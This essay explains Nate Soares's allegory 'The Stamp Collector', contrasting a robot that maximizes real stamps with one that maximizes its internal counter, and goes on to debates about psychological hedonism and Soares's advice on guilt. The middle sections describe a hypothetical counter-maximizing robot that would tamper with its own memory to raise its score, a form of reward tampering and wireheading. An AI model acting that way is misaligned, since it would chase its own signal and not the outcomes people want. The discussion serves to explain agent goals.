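# Nate Soares's "The Stamp Collector": the argument that agents can value the world and not only their own feelings

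## What the essay says and how its robot argument works

Nate Soares's *The Stamp Collector* (2015) is a short allegory about a robot that collects stamps. Soares uses it to argue that an agent which sees the world only through its sensors can still have goals about the world itself, not only about something inside its own head. He left Google in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is now its president, as Gioino reported in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026). The institute is a Berkeley nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI behave as intended.

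The essay first appeared on Soares's blog, Minding Our Way, near the start of "Replacing Guilt", a series of forty posts on motivation. One bibliography dates it to 26 April 2015, but the day is uncertain because Soares announced the allegory for "tomorrow" in the series opener, *Replacing guilt* (2015), which the discussion site LessWrong dates to 19 April. He also posted the essay on LessWrong, and the Effective Altruism Forum now hosts the whole series.

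"The Stamp Collector" tells two stories. In the first, some "naïve philosophers" meet a robot that always picks whatever leads to more stamps. They learn that it works from a model in its head and conclude that it was never after stamps, only a high number in its memory. In the second, similar philosophers watch people and decide that people maximize pleasure, even when someone gives money to charity or a mother jumps in front of a car to save her child. The second story is aimed at psychological hedonism, the claim that everything people do is ultimately for their own pleasure or to avoid their own pain. The robot comes first because its workings are simple enough to write down.

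An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it expects them to cause. Its world model is its internal picture of its surroundings, which it builds from sense data and uses to predict the effects of its actions. The world state is how things are outside the agent's records and feelings, such as how many stamps are in the robot's inventory. The stamp counter is the place in the robot's memory that records how many stamps it has. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Soares and the philosophers in his essay disagree about whether the robot's utility function scores outcomes by the stamps in the inventory or by the number in the counter.

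### From the model to the counter

The robot ignores dice, bottle caps, aluminum cans and twigs unless it predicts that it can trade them for stamps in the next turn or two, so the philosophers name it the stamp collector. After they discover computers, they work out that a program in the robot's head produces all this behaviour. The program builds its world model from only a few sensors, in the robot's eyes and inside its inventory.

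One of the philosophers argues that the program can't be maximizing stamps, because it has access only to its model of the inventory and can't maximize something it has no access to. Since the stamp counter is inside the robot's head, the philosopher concludes that the program must be maximizing the counter.

The philosophers are right that the program acts only on its model. If the model wrongly includes a stamp under the table, the robot will look under the table. Soares rejects their further conclusion that the robot must be maximizing its counter rather than stamps. If a lack of "true access" rules out the stamps, it rules out the counter as well, because the counter is a physical pattern in hardware. The program affects the counter through a chain of causes, and it affects the stamps through a longer chain that includes the robot's limbs. Soares calls the philosophers' mistake the homunculus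 error, because they picture a little man inside the robot who has real command over everything in the skull and none over anything beyond it. There is no such man, and no "magic circle" separates the robot's memory from its inventory.

The robot almost never misreads a register, whereas its camera may well mistake a label for a stamp. This difference in reliability affects how well the robot collects stamps, but it doesn't settle what the robot is trying to achieve. An archer controls the bow far better than where the arrow lands, and still aims at the target. The homunculus point, however, shows only that the program's actions can change both the counter and the inventory. It leaves open which of them guides the robot's choices.

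Soares also objects that the explanation relies on the same property it is supposed to explain. "It chooses stamps because it chooses a higher counter" explains one choice by another, which leaves choosing itself unexplained. He compares this to saying that a wall is red because it is made of tiny red atoms, and to the old idea that living flesh responds to mental commands because it contains élan vital, a life force.

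A LessWrong commenter partly defended the idea of élan vital. A dead body looks much like a living one for the first few minutes, and the idea at least locates the change in the body and not in its surroundings. The commenter thought the mistake was to treat the phrase as a sufficient answer. That seems right, and it also applies to the counter. "It maximizes its counter" is not a sufficient explanation by itself, but one can go on to describe a machine that would do this. Soares does so after describing his own machine.

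### The choice algorithm and its rival

His explanation breaks choosing down into steps that a computer can carry out:

1. Use sense data to build a world model, including an estimate of how many stamps are in the inventory.
2. Go through the available actions.
3. For each action, predict how many stamps the inventory would hold if the robot took it.
4. Output the action with the highest prediction.

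To set this beside its rival, write o(a) for the outcome that the robot's model predicts for an action a. Write stamps(o) for the number of stamps in the inventory in that outcome, and counter(o) for the number in the stamp counter. Then the two machines are:

**Stamp design:** choose the action a with the largest stamps(o(a)).

**Counter design:** choose the action a with the largest counter(o(a)).

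Soares grants that one could build the counter design, and that it counts as an explanation. The philosophers began from the fact that the robot has only a model to go on, but the two formulas show that this fact favours neither design. The counter design relies on a model just as much, since it has to predict what each action will do to its own memory.

The stamp design and the counter design behave alike as long as the counter matches the inventory. Suppose the robot has 5 stamps and its counter stands at 5. It can take one stamp, or it can take a bottle cap that a trader will swap for two stamps next turn. The stamp design predicts 6 stamps if it takes the stamp and 7 if it takes the bottle cap. The counter design predicts counts of 6 and 7. Both take the bottle cap, so the philosophers could watch the robot make such choices for years without learning which design it has.

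The robot's computation uses only predictions about stamps, never the stamps themselves, and Soares thinks that is enough for it to pursue actual stamps. If its model correlates with the world, and it takes the actions that it predicts will lead to more actual stamps, it will tend to accumulate stamps. When the model is wrong, the robot will fail to get the stamps it predicted, but it was still pursuing something outside its head.

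### Tampering with the counter

The designs can only be told apart when the counter doesn't match the inventory. In the story, an experimenter finds a way to raise the counter directly and offers the robot a choice between taking one stamp and taking no stamps but having ten added to the counter.

Both designs again start with 5 stamps and a counter at 5. The stamp design predicts that it will have 6 stamps if it takes the stamp and 5 if it tampers with the counter, so it takes the stamp. The counter design predicts that the counter will read 6 if it takes the stamp and 15 if it tampers, so it tampers. The philosophers expect the robot to tamper, but it takes the stamp.

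With the stamp design, the robot ranks the option of tampering before it acts, using its current model. In that model, the inventory would still hold 5 stamps after the tampering. The robot might well believe afterwards that it had 15, if the counter is where it keeps its estimate, but that later belief doesn't affect the ranking.

All this depends on the robot's model representing the tampering as tampering. If a robot designed to collect stamps mistakes the offer for a gift of ten real stamps, it will accept the tampering, and an observer will wrongly conclude that it maximizes its counter. Conversely, a robot designed to maximize its counter will take the stamp if its model leaves out the tampering's effect on its memory.

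| Design | What the model predicts about the tampering | Score for one stamp | Score for tampering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamp | Counter rises, inventory stays the same | 6 | 5 | Stamp |
| Counter | Counter rises, inventory stays the same | 6 | 15 | Tampering |
| Stamp | Ten more stamps arrive | 6 | 15 | Tampering |
| Counter | Nothing changes | 6 | 5 | Stamp |

A robot designed to maximize its counter could also be mistaken for a stamp collector if the sensor inside its inventory corrects the counter a moment after the tampering. A robot that cares about its count next turn then has no reason to want the ten points, because it expects to lose them. The experimenter therefore needs a change that lasts and a robot that expects it to last. The experimenter could check the robot's understanding separately, for instance by raising the counter without asking and seeing whether the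 robot then tries to trade away stamps it does not have.

The robot is a thought experiment, and Soares made up its answer. The story can show that a stamp maximizer is a coherent kind of machine and that it would behave differently from a counter maximizer. To find out which kind an actual agent is, we would have to examine that agent.

### Stampyness

The philosophers reply that if the robot refused ten points on its counter, refusing must have been worth more than ten stamps' worth of "stampyness", their name for the robot's internal measure of how much an action would increase its stamp counter. So the experimenter offers the robot a choice between one stamp and a counter increase equal to the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, applied to Graham's number, which is already too large to write out. The robot takes the stamp. The philosophers conclude that the stampyness of refusing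 must grow with the size of the offer refused.

No physical memory could hold such a number, so the last offer, a choice between one stamp and having the counter set to its maximum, is the clearest test. A robot designed to maximize its counter could do no better than the second option, but this robot takes the stamp. The philosophers then propose yet another counter, this one for "micro-stampyness", which they say the robot receives the instant it selects an action, before anyone can interfere.

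This final version fits any choice the robot makes, because the philosophers can always give the chosen action a micro-stampyness of 1 and every other action 0, so that the robot has maximized micro-stampyness. They could have done the same if it had chosen the tampering. Since the hypothesis fits both choices, it gives no reason to expect either, and the philosophers have learned nothing from three experiments. The stamp design lets anyone predict the robot's choice by counting the stamps on offer beforehand. If the robot had taken the maximum counter while understanding the offer, Soares would have been wrong about it.

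The philosophers could make a better argument than the ones Soares gives them. Any program that picks the best option must compute a score for each option in its memory and pick the highest. The stamp design does this too, because its predictions of 6 and 5 are numbers in its memory and it selects the larger. They could therefore argue that it maximizes an internal quantity after all.

The stamp-collecting robot seeks a high score only in the sense that it uses the score to compare actions. It doesn't choose actions by predicting how they will affect its future scores. Suppose it could either gain a single stamp or be rewired so that every later comparison came out at a million. It would predict how many stamps the rewiring would bring in and, if the answer was none, take the single stamp. A robot that was trying to get high scores would accept the rewiring. Both robots pick the action with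 the highest internal score, so we can't tell what each is trying to get until we know what its score measures.

### Is the counter design really more complicated?

Before running the test, Soares already leans towards the stamp design because he considers the counter design "a strictly more complicated hypothesis" that therefore "gets a complexity penalty". He is applying Occam's razor, the principle that when two explanations fit the facts equally well, the one that takes less to specify deserves more credence. Both designs predict the world, but the stamp design then simply reads off the number of stamps, while the counter design has the extra step of predicting how that outcome would affect a certain place in memory before reading off the number there.

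The count is fair for the two programs as Soares describes them. His world model already represents how many stamps are in the inventory, so the stamp design doesn't have to add the concept of a stamp, while the counter design has to add a model of the robot's own memory.

But someone building the robot from scratch would have to decide whether forgeries, torn halves, postmarked stamps and photographs of stamps count as stamps, or the program would settle these cases by accident. The function stamps(o) could therefore be long, while counter(o) needs little more than an address in memory. Something still has to increase the counter when stamps arrive, but this could be a crude sensor that fires at anything small, flat and perforated. A robot with such a sensor and a rule to increase the counter could learn from experience that collecting stamps increases it. It would then collect them as keenly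 as Soares's robot does, without anyone having defined a stamp.

In Soares's defence, a robot that gets good at predicting when its sensor will fire will probably end up with something like the concept of a stamp in its world model. The stamp design could plausibly use that concept, but a person or process would still have to pick it out from everything else the robot had learned, which is not obviously simpler than giving a memory address. So "strictly" is too strong, because which design is simpler depends on what the world model already contains. How a trained system could come to have either goal is a separate problem.

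Soares's argument depends little on which design is simpler, because a complexity penalty only sets the odds before the evidence comes in. Suppose, for illustration, that the counter design were simpler by 20 bits, which would favour it by about a million to one. Suppose also that a counter maximizer mistakenly takes the stamp once in a hundred trials, while a stamp maximizer practically always takes it. If the robot takes the stamp three times in a row, that result is a million times more likely from a stamp maximizer, which cancels the counter design's initial advantage. This calculation is weak because it assumes that mistakes are independent. A robot that misunderstands the first offer will probably misunderstand the next two as well, so an experimenter would do better to check what the robot's model contains than to argue about complexity.

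### Dancing

Soares concludes from the failure of micro-stampyness that the philosophers imagined an agent that treats actions as ends. The robot instead rates actions "according to what they achieve; they do not themselves have intrinsic worth."

A LessWrong commenter thought this misleading and offered dancing as a counterexample, since dancing mainly achieves dancing. The commenter argued that an agent may value some features of an action for their own sake, whatever follows from it, and that this could be the most elegant explanation for some patterns of behaviour. A reply disagreed, arguing that the action is a specific sequence of muscle contractions and that the dancer uses them to try to achieve an outcome, which is a beautiful pattern of motion or someone's perception of one.

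The reply works for much dancing. A performer who gets the steps wrong has tried and failed, which is hard to make sense of if the attempt was the whole point. But if "having performed this action" can count as part of the outcome, then every choice is a choice of outcome, and the claim that agents rate actions by what they achieve becomes as empty as micro-stampyness. To keep some content in the claim, we have to ask what the dancer would accept as a substitute. Suppose a machine could move the dancer's limbs through the same pattern in front of the same audience. A dancer who wants the pattern should be content with that. If the dancer refuses because they want to do the dancing themselves, they value the doing, and the commenter is right about them.

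So the sentence about intrinsic worth is true of the robot, whose utility function counts only stamps, but it is too strong as a rule for every agent. Soares could drop the general rule and keep his argument. He needs only the claim that an agent can rank its actions by the world state it predicts will result, and an agent that also cares about how it acts can still do that.

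## Whether people, too, care about more than their own feelings

In Soares's second story, the philosophers first watch humans eat good food, have sex and earn money to spend on pleasant things later, all of which fits their theory. They explain the gift to charity by saying that giving the money must have felt better than spending it. When the mother jumps in front of the car, one of them starts to explain that the "immediate micro-pleasure" of choosing to jump must have been even greater, but Soares cuts the philosopher off mid-sentence.

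The mother is a hard case for psychological hedonism because she may not live to enjoy anything. To defend the theory, the philosophers say that whatever she chose carried micro-pleasure, a reward that nobody can observe. They used micro-stampyness in the same way to defend their claim about the stamp counter.

Soares needs to show both that people can care about the world and that they do. The robot supports only the first claim. If working from a model doesn't stop the robot from caring about the world, it doesn't stop people either. But the robot's choices are invented, so they can't show that people do care about it. A hedonist could reply that human beings happen to follow the counter design. Most hedonists would want to treat the question as empirical anyway. Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, notes that few of them regard psychological hedonism as a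 necessary truth. They take it to be a fact about human psychology, to be established in the laboratory.

### What "want" means

In the next post of the series, Soares responds to the claim that people only do what they want. He argues that if "want" means whatever people do, he needs other words to distinguish what he does for enjoyment, such as stargazing and studying physics, from what he does for the sake of others, such as giving to charity. These activities feel very different to him.

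The philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) makes a similar point about logic in *Psychological Egoism*. Every voluntary action trivially comes from a motive of the agent's own, but it doesn't follow that the motive is always selfish. The claim that it is always selfish is a factual one and could be false. For Feinberg, whether a motive is selfish depends on what it aims at, not on whose motive it is.

This refutes a bad argument for hedonism, but hedonism could still be true. If "pleasure" means a particular kind of feeling, the claim that people ultimately pursue only pleasure is definite. To test it, we need cases where someone can have the feeling without the outcome that usually produces it, or the outcome without the feeling.

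### The dog and the dollar

Soares offers a thought experiment in which a person lives alone in the woods with a twelve-year-old dog they raised from a puppy. A psychologist who can alter perceptions offers the person a dollar for permission to shoot the dog, erase the person's memory of the conversation, and make everything look and feel exactly as it would have if the dog had lived. Anyone else who would have seen the dog will still see it.

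Soares reports that most people refuse the offer, though he cites no survey. Like the tampering test, the offer preserves the record but destroys the thing recorded. The person knows when deciding that the dog will die, so their later ignorance makes the offer acceptable only if they care solely about how things will seem.

A hedonist could object that the pang of agreeing to the shooting, however brief, outweighs the pleasure a dollar would bring. A better test would be to offer a million dollars and promise to remove the pang at once. Someone who still refused would be giving up a great deal of pleasure for a dog they would never miss.

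A critic on LessWrong, in *Thoughts on The Replacing Guilt Series*, agrees that people are not hedonists but thinks one should take the dollar. The illusory dog would push back when stroked and chase squirrels convincingly. The critic even imagines an illusion so thorough that one could dig a real hole with the dog's bones. If nothing important has changed, the critic argues, a person who refuses is clinging to the word "real". The critic considers that word a useful rule of thumb, because interfering with a complicated world tends to go wrong, but thinks refusing makes sense only if one distrusts the psychologists.

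Another commenter replied that people may have preferences about things they could never detect. Suppose someone is being tortured on a spaceship that is accelerating away too fast for us ever to interact with it again. We can still prefer that someone rescue them. This commenter also wants a dog's wagging tail to mean that the dog is content, and a phantom dog has no mind and so cannot be content. The critic conceded that the spaceship preference was coherent, and explained that "nothing of importance changes" was an assumption of the thought experiment.

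That assumption settles the question in advance, because the offer is meant to test whether a dog's death matters to its owner when the owner can't tell that it happened. The critic makes a better point in warning against drawing conclusions about human nature from fantastic scenarios, as the history of a more famous scenario shows.

### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. In his 1989 version, they would plug in for the rest of their lives and forget having done so. Philosophers have mostly used the machine to argue against the claim that only how a life feels from the inside makes it good for the person living it. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* also treats people's refusal to plug in as a counterexample to psychological hedonism, since most people seem to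 prefer the less pleasant option.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 66 of 79 students preferred reality to the machine, but about a third of those 66 gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would break down. Hindriks and Douven used a shorter version of the scenario and found a smaller majority for reality.

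In 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Their answers varied with what he told them about their real lives, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. Weijers also tried to remove the effect of people's preference for the familiar, by asking whether a stranger called Boris should choose the machine. According to *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, about 55 percent thought he should.

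| Survey | Choice | Share favouring real life |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Leave real life for the machine | 84% |
| Hindriks and Douven | The same, in a shorter version | 71% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an unknown real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for life as a rich artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Weijers | Advise a stranger | about 45% |

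De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they have, whether or not it is real. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he still gives this status quo bias, along with risk aversion, as a reason to doubt Nozick's reading. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that De Brigard's samples were too small and that his scenarios treated people's relationships differently from Nozick's. Weijers grants that the difference in how relationships were treated may have inflated the effect, but thinks a real effect remains.

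These surveys weaken the case that people value reality for its own sake, but they give little support to hedonism. Someone who cared only about pleasure should have left the machine for Monaco if that life promised to be more enjoyable, yet half the students stayed. They may have wanted to keep the life they had, which is different from wanting to feel good. Psychological hedonism is also a claim about everyone, so a few sincere exceptions would refute it. In the prison version, 3 of De Brigard's 24 students chose prison, but I wouldn't put much weight on three answers to a hypothetical question.

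The dog example can also be reversed. Suppose a person learns that the dog by the fire has been an illusion for years, and that the real one, kept in a kennel, will be shot tomorrow unless they pay a dollar. Whether or not they pay, they will forget the conversation and the illusion will continue. Paying changes nothing they will ever feel, so neither pleasure nor habit explains a decision to pay. If most dog owners would pay, as they probably would, status quo bias can't fully explain the original case.

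### Lincoln's pigs and Elaine's shocks

Hedonists often cite the pleasure people get from helping as evidence for their view. Feinberg retells a perhaps apocryphal story in which Abraham Lincoln stops a coach to pull piglets out of the mud, then insists he acted selfishly, because he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left their mother to worry. Feinberg answers that Lincoln could not have got peace of mind from the rescue unless he already cared about the pigs. He also borrows William James's comparison to an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic even though burning coal is not the purpose of the voyage.

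The idea goes back to the English clergyman Joseph Butler. Garson (2016) quotes Butler's 1726 sermons in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*. Butler held that our appetites are for external things, and that getting those things could not please us unless we already had an appetite for them.

The comparison with the liner works because something can regularly accompany an action without being its purpose. But Lincoln's relief doesn't prove that he cared about the pigs, as Feinberg claims it does. A car alarm can spoil the afternoon of someone who doesn't care about the car. Squealing pigs may simply have upset Lincoln, and he may have wanted only to stop being upset. To find out, we would need to know whether a way to forget the pigs would have satisfied him just as well.

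The psychologist Daniel Batson designed experiments to study a similar question. *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes one in which students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The broadcast was a recording, and Elaine was acting. After her second trial, she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked whether the student watching would take her place.

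Batson's team varied how easily students could escape and how much empathy they felt. Some students could leave if they refused to help, while others would have to watch eight more trials. To raise or lower empathy, the team presented Elaine as someone whose values and interests were either much like the student's own or quite different. If empathy makes people help only because watching is unpleasant, students who feel it should leave when they can. If it makes them want Elaine to be spared, being able to leave should make little difference to whether they help.

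| | Easy escape | Hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% took her place | 64% took her place |
| High empathy | 91% took her place | 82% took her place |

The students with little empathy behaved as the hedonist would expect, and only 18 percent volunteered when they could walk out. Among students with more empathy, 91 percent volunteered even when they could leave. Each group had only about eleven students, but the gap is very large.

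Still, students who left the room would remember Elaine, so those who felt for her might have helped to avoid feeling guilty all evening, which is Lincoln's explanation again. Batson and his colleagues went on to test other selfish motives one at a time. In a 1986 study, students read notes from Janet, a lonely first-year student, and could offer to spend time with her. Some believed that nobody would ever know if they declined. Students asked to imagine Janet's feelings offered more time, whether or not others would find out. Fear of other people's disapproval therefore can't explain the effect, but the students might still have wanted to avoid disapproving of themselves.

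### Sober and Wilson turn to evolution

In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that such experiments could not settle the matter. If an experimenter removes one selfish reward, the hedonist can propose a subtler one that predicts the same behaviour. Sober and Wilson instead asked which kind of motive natural selection was more likely to have given parents.

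As Garson sets out the argument, Sober and Wilson compare a parent who ultimately wants the child to do well with one who ultimately wants pleasure and gets it from looking after the child. Both kinds of parent need only beliefs and desires, so both were about equally available to evolution, and neither should burn more energy than the other. But the pleasure-seeking parent is less reliable, because the care ends if the parent ever stops believing that it will be pleasant.

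Stephen Stich replied that evolution could have fixed that belief so firmly that no evidence would change it. The two parents would then behave alike. Garson answered that the hedonistic design still has an extra part that a mutation could break, and that small differences in reliability add up over evolutionary time.

This argument is close to Soares's complaint that the counter design has an extra step, and has a similar weakness. Animals presumably sought pleasure and avoided pain long before any of them could represent another creature's welfare, so adding a new source of pleasure may have been a smaller change than adding a direct concern for others' welfare. The argument gives some support to the case for altruism, but I would put more weight on the evidence from Batson's students.

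### The hedonist's best reply

Matthew Silverstein, who defends hedonism in *In Defense of Happiness* (2000), accepts that people want to stay out of the experience machine. He argues that pleasure shapes how all our desires form, including that one. On this view, people come to value contact with reality because it has accompanied pleasure throughout their lives, so their refusal to enter the machine reflects this history and doesn't show that anything beyond pleasure is valuable.

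A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum went further and claimed that our desires have always referred to felt states, though with "levels of indirection and shortcuts". When people say they want dogs and children, they may want certain feelings without knowing it, just as people wanted water long before they knew that it was H₂O. But someone who wants water is reassured to learn that a glass contains H₂O, whereas the dog's owner isn't reassured to learn that all the feelings will stay intact. The commenter predicts that people will accept the claim as they come to understand themselves better, though what people say now counts against this prediction.

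Heathwood's own theory creates another difficulty for explaining every desire by pleasure. According to the theory, a sensation such as the warmth of the sun is pleasant, roughly, because the person feeling it wants to be feeling it for its own sake. If so, explaining all wanting by pleasure is circular. Hedonists who think pleasure is a distinctive feeling will reject the theory.

Silverstein's reply is the stronger of the two, but it concerns where desires come from, and Garson shows why that doesn't settle what people ultimately want. He rejects what he calls inferential hedonism, the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure and want other things because they believe those things will bring it. He accepts reinforcement hedonism, the claim that people may ultimately want anything, including another person's welfare, but that a desire lasts only if satisfying it, or just imagining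 it satisfied, gives them pleasure.

In an experiment, the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson let a rat drink sugar water and made it nauseous some hours later. The rat still went for the sugar water at the next opportunity, but felt sick as soon as it tasted the water and quickly lost interest. Garson takes this to show that a feeling can change what an animal pursues without being the thing it pursues. He admits that inferential hedonism could also explain the result, and relies on Sober and Wilson's case against it.

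### A cause that is not the goal

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, has a more detailed account of how this could work. He proposes that the brain gives each thought a valence, a score for how appealing the thought is at that moment, and that people pursue plans when the thought of them scores well. When something pleasant or painful happens, whatever the person is thinking about gains or loses appeal. The thought can be about anything the person has a concept of, including things in the outside world.

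Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, yet the idea of taking it barely appeals to him, because his brain's scores respond strongly to first-hand experience and hardly at all to reading. As he notes, people get addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about it. He describes no temptation. If predicted pleasure drove choice directly, he should feel tempted and then resist, even if, as a hedonist might say, he also foresees the harm and has weighed it against the pleasure.

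Byrnes applies the same idea to wireheading, which means raising one's own reward or pleasure signal directly. The term comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains until they collapsed. Someone with a weak wireheading drive wants to feel good, other things being equal, while someone with a strong one would do anything to feel good. Byrnes thinks that almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one, because a brain would develop the strong drive only if nothing except feeling good had ever appealed to it. This fits the surveys fairly well, since many people would choose the machine on some terms and few treat pleasure as worthless.

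If Byrnes is right, there is something like micro-pleasure after all. The mother finds the thought of her child safe on the pavement overwhelmingly appealing, and this is part of why she jumps. But she has that thought before she moves. If the thought were all she wanted, she could stand still and imagine the child safe. She jumps because she predicts that otherwise the car will hit the child. The valence of her thoughts, like the robot's score, lets her compare actions, and she compares them by what she predicts will happen to the child.

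People sometimes pursue the pleasant thought instead, as when they daydream about a finished novel or leave a letter from the hospital unopened. That looks quite different from jumping in front of a car. Byrnes also doesn't have to invent valence after each choice, as the philosophers do with micro-pleasure. He notes, for example, that nausea makes even the plan to eat cake unappealing, which one can check before anyone chooses. His account of the brain may be wrong in its details, but the mother's case depends only on the difference between what moves her and what she is trying to bring about.

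If Garson is right, the hedonist is partly right too, because the mother's concern would fade if it lost every connection with pleasure. Her love would depend on pleasure to survive, but it would still be love for the child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Piccinini and Schulz would count such a desire as altruistic, but only "non-classically", because she has it as a result of having been rewarded.

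One LessWrong commenter accepts that altruism exists but argues that, because evolution favours whatever spreads genes, people are best modelled as maximizing an internal counter. The commenter adds that people give more to charity when others are watching. But the spread of a person's genes is a fact about the world over many generations, and nobody keeps a running total of it in their head. Selection explains why parents tend to love their children, but that love isn't a plan to spread genes. If it were, people would not use contraception. Giving more when watched shows that reputation is one motive for giving, but the students who had imagined Janet's loneliness offered her more of their time even when they believed that nobody would know.

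## How the essay is used as advice about guilt and motivation

Soares wrote the allegory for people who feel guilty about how they spend their lives. He thinks guilt or shame drives many people. Some binge-watch television and then work hard the next day out of guilt, while others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they are exhausted. He often sees this among effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. Soares wants to replace guilt entirely with intrinsic motivation, meaning acting for one's own reasons.

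Soares uses "listless guilt" to mean the vague feeling, after twelve hours of video games, that one ought to be doing something else. Many of his effective altruist friends instead feel guilty about particular failures, which he thinks is at least as bad. In his experience, listless guilt is more common among people who believe that nobody can matter, or that everything people do is selfish. They only half believe this and still want something more. Soares uses "The Stamp Collector" to argue against the belief that people can care only about what happens in their own heads.

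Soares adds that true selfishness doesn't lead to listless guilt, so anyone who feels it may care about something beyond themselves. But guilt can also come from other people's standards. Someone whose parents prized hard work may feel guilty about an idle Sunday without wanting to get anything done. The feeling is a good reason to look for something one cares about, but it doesn't show that such a thing exists.

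Players interviewed for *It's a good distraction from the mayhem of reality* (2025), a study of video games during the COVID-19 pandemic, described something close to listless guilt. They felt guilty about playing when they could have been doing something more productive, and some spoke of "wasting my life". Others welcomed lockdown as a chance for "guilt-free" gaming. Lockdown gave them no argument against nihilism, so their relief suggests that the guilt had depended on what else they could have been doing. *Understanding the Phenomenon of Binge-Watching* (2020), a systematic review, links binge-watching to regret or guilt and lists loneliness among the motives of problem viewers, so a lonely viewer may need company more than an argument against hedonism.

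### From vague guilt to specific guilt

Soares's advice comes in four steps:

1. Accept that one can care about the world. The robot, the dog and the argument about the word "want" all serve this step.
2. Say aloud that one can care about the state of the world and that one wants it to change.
3. Imagine being omnipotent and ask what one would change. Soares tells readers to pass over ideas that merely sound nice and look for those that stir something in the chest.
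4. Settle on something to fight for.

The choice can be modest, such as getting richer or helping one person out of a terrible situation. The robot argument defends altruism, but it also allows for personal gain, because it is about goals outside the head, and owning a house is such a goal. Soares doesn't expect people to be sure of their choice. Akash, a LessWrong user who summarized every essay in the series, takes him to mean that it is very hard to know what we care about, but that some things are so plainly terrible that we can start working on them anyway.

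The advice is meant to make guilt specific, not to remove it. A person who felt vaguely bad about an evening of Netflix may now feel bad because they could have spent it on the cause they chose. Soares admits that this often hurts more, but he thinks specific guilt is easier to deal with. The part containing the allegory is a small share of the series, lasting about 45 minutes in the audiobook, while the four parts after it take more than four and a half hours.

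One of Soares's later examples is someone who wakes up with a hangover and feels that last night's party was a waste. He would have them work out what they should have done instead, down to the chapter of the book they should have been reading. If they decide they should have worked overtime and given the money away, he has them imagine never giving again. If that comes as a relief, they can drop the obligation.

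If it doesn't, they should find out why. They may discover that they want their friends to think them generous. If so, they should imagine that their friends will think this however little they give, and ask again whether they could stop. This resembles offering the robot a higher counter and no stamps, because they would keep the reputation without donating. Someone who still doesn't want to stop has found a reason to give that doesn't depend on what their friends think.

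People who feel guilty about not working more can ask whether they could have done so at a pace they could keep up. Any guilt that remains should concern a habit, such as giving in whenever friends want to go out. Soares compares guilt to a threat, which works only if nobody has to carry it out. When the same guilt keeps coming back, he recommends experimenting with whatever triggers the habit. In Akash's version of this advice, someone who starts watching YouTube at 11:30 and fails to stop at midnight should change what they do at 11:30.

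Soares would keep one part of guilt, the jolt of realizing that you have hurt somebody. He gives the example of coming home at eleven to find his girlfriend worried, because she had expected him around nine and he hadn't called. He thinks people should learn their lesson from that jolt without spending days on regret. In *Not because you should*, he also advises people never to treat "should" as a reason for doing something. The last parts of the series suggest replacing guilt with resolve, drawn from looking squarely at what is wrong with the world.

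### People who already have a cause

Soares warns that readers who already feel strong, specific guilt should consider skipping the step of looking for something to fight for. Many people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe are probably in this group. They already have a cause, and no single day's work will finish it. Looking harder for what is wrong with the world may only give them more to feel guilty about, whereas asking what pace they can sustain could help them at once. One compiler of mental health resources on the Effective Altruism Forum advises readers who aren't new to effective altruism to start with "Drop your obligations", the part of the series after the one that contains "The Stamp Collector".

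Scammell and DivineMango (2022), in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, recommend the series to people troubled by the risk from AI. They call it a great starting place for any reader and separately list its essays on facing a dark world. They also warn that an approach that works well for one person may be bad for another, and some of the advice they collect conflicts. For example, Soares holds that "we will be measured only by what actually happens," while Duncan Sabien, another writer on their list, suggests that people judge themselves by whether they did the best they could with what they had.

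Sabien's standard looks safer for someone working on AI risk, because nobody controls the outcome alone and a sensible project can fail. Soares could reply that he uses outcomes to choose actions, not to judge people, since he denies that there are bad people. But a reader who already lies awake over the fate of humanity may well feel judged by outcomes anyway.

Three people told Soares that he had broken their motivation. One cared less about their work, another could no longer force themselves to work, and the third could no longer spur themselves on with guilt. He answered that this was partly what he intended, and that the next essays would offer another source of motivation. Someone who loses one motive before finding another could still lose their job. On Goodreads, the reviewer Gavin praises the series but would discourage anyone without "lots of slack, support, and stomach for horrible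 facts" from reading it.

### What readers report

One LessWrong commenter had always thought Christianity was their only reason for caring about the outside world. After losing their faith, they were puzzled to find that they still wanted to give to charity. They were fairly sure they would be happier giving half as much and spending the rest on visiting close friends in Guatemala, but they didn't want to do that. They eventually concluded that goodness can be an end in itself. The commenter fits Soares's picture of people who care about others and think they need an excuse. However, they had worked this out before reading the allegory, and had written their own article about it, so their story doesn't show that the allegory changes minds.

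Jiwesh, another Goodreads reviewer, is closer to the reader Soares had in mind. Jiwesh was prone to listless guilt, had found that telling oneself nothing matters didn't make it go away, and credits the essays with several epiphanies. Aayush Kucheria reports that they have removed much of the guilt from their motivation for two months so far, and calls this "one rough data point". Of 300 Goodreads ratings of the book, 58 percent are five stars and 1 percent are one star, though people who dislike a self-help book often don't finish or rate it.

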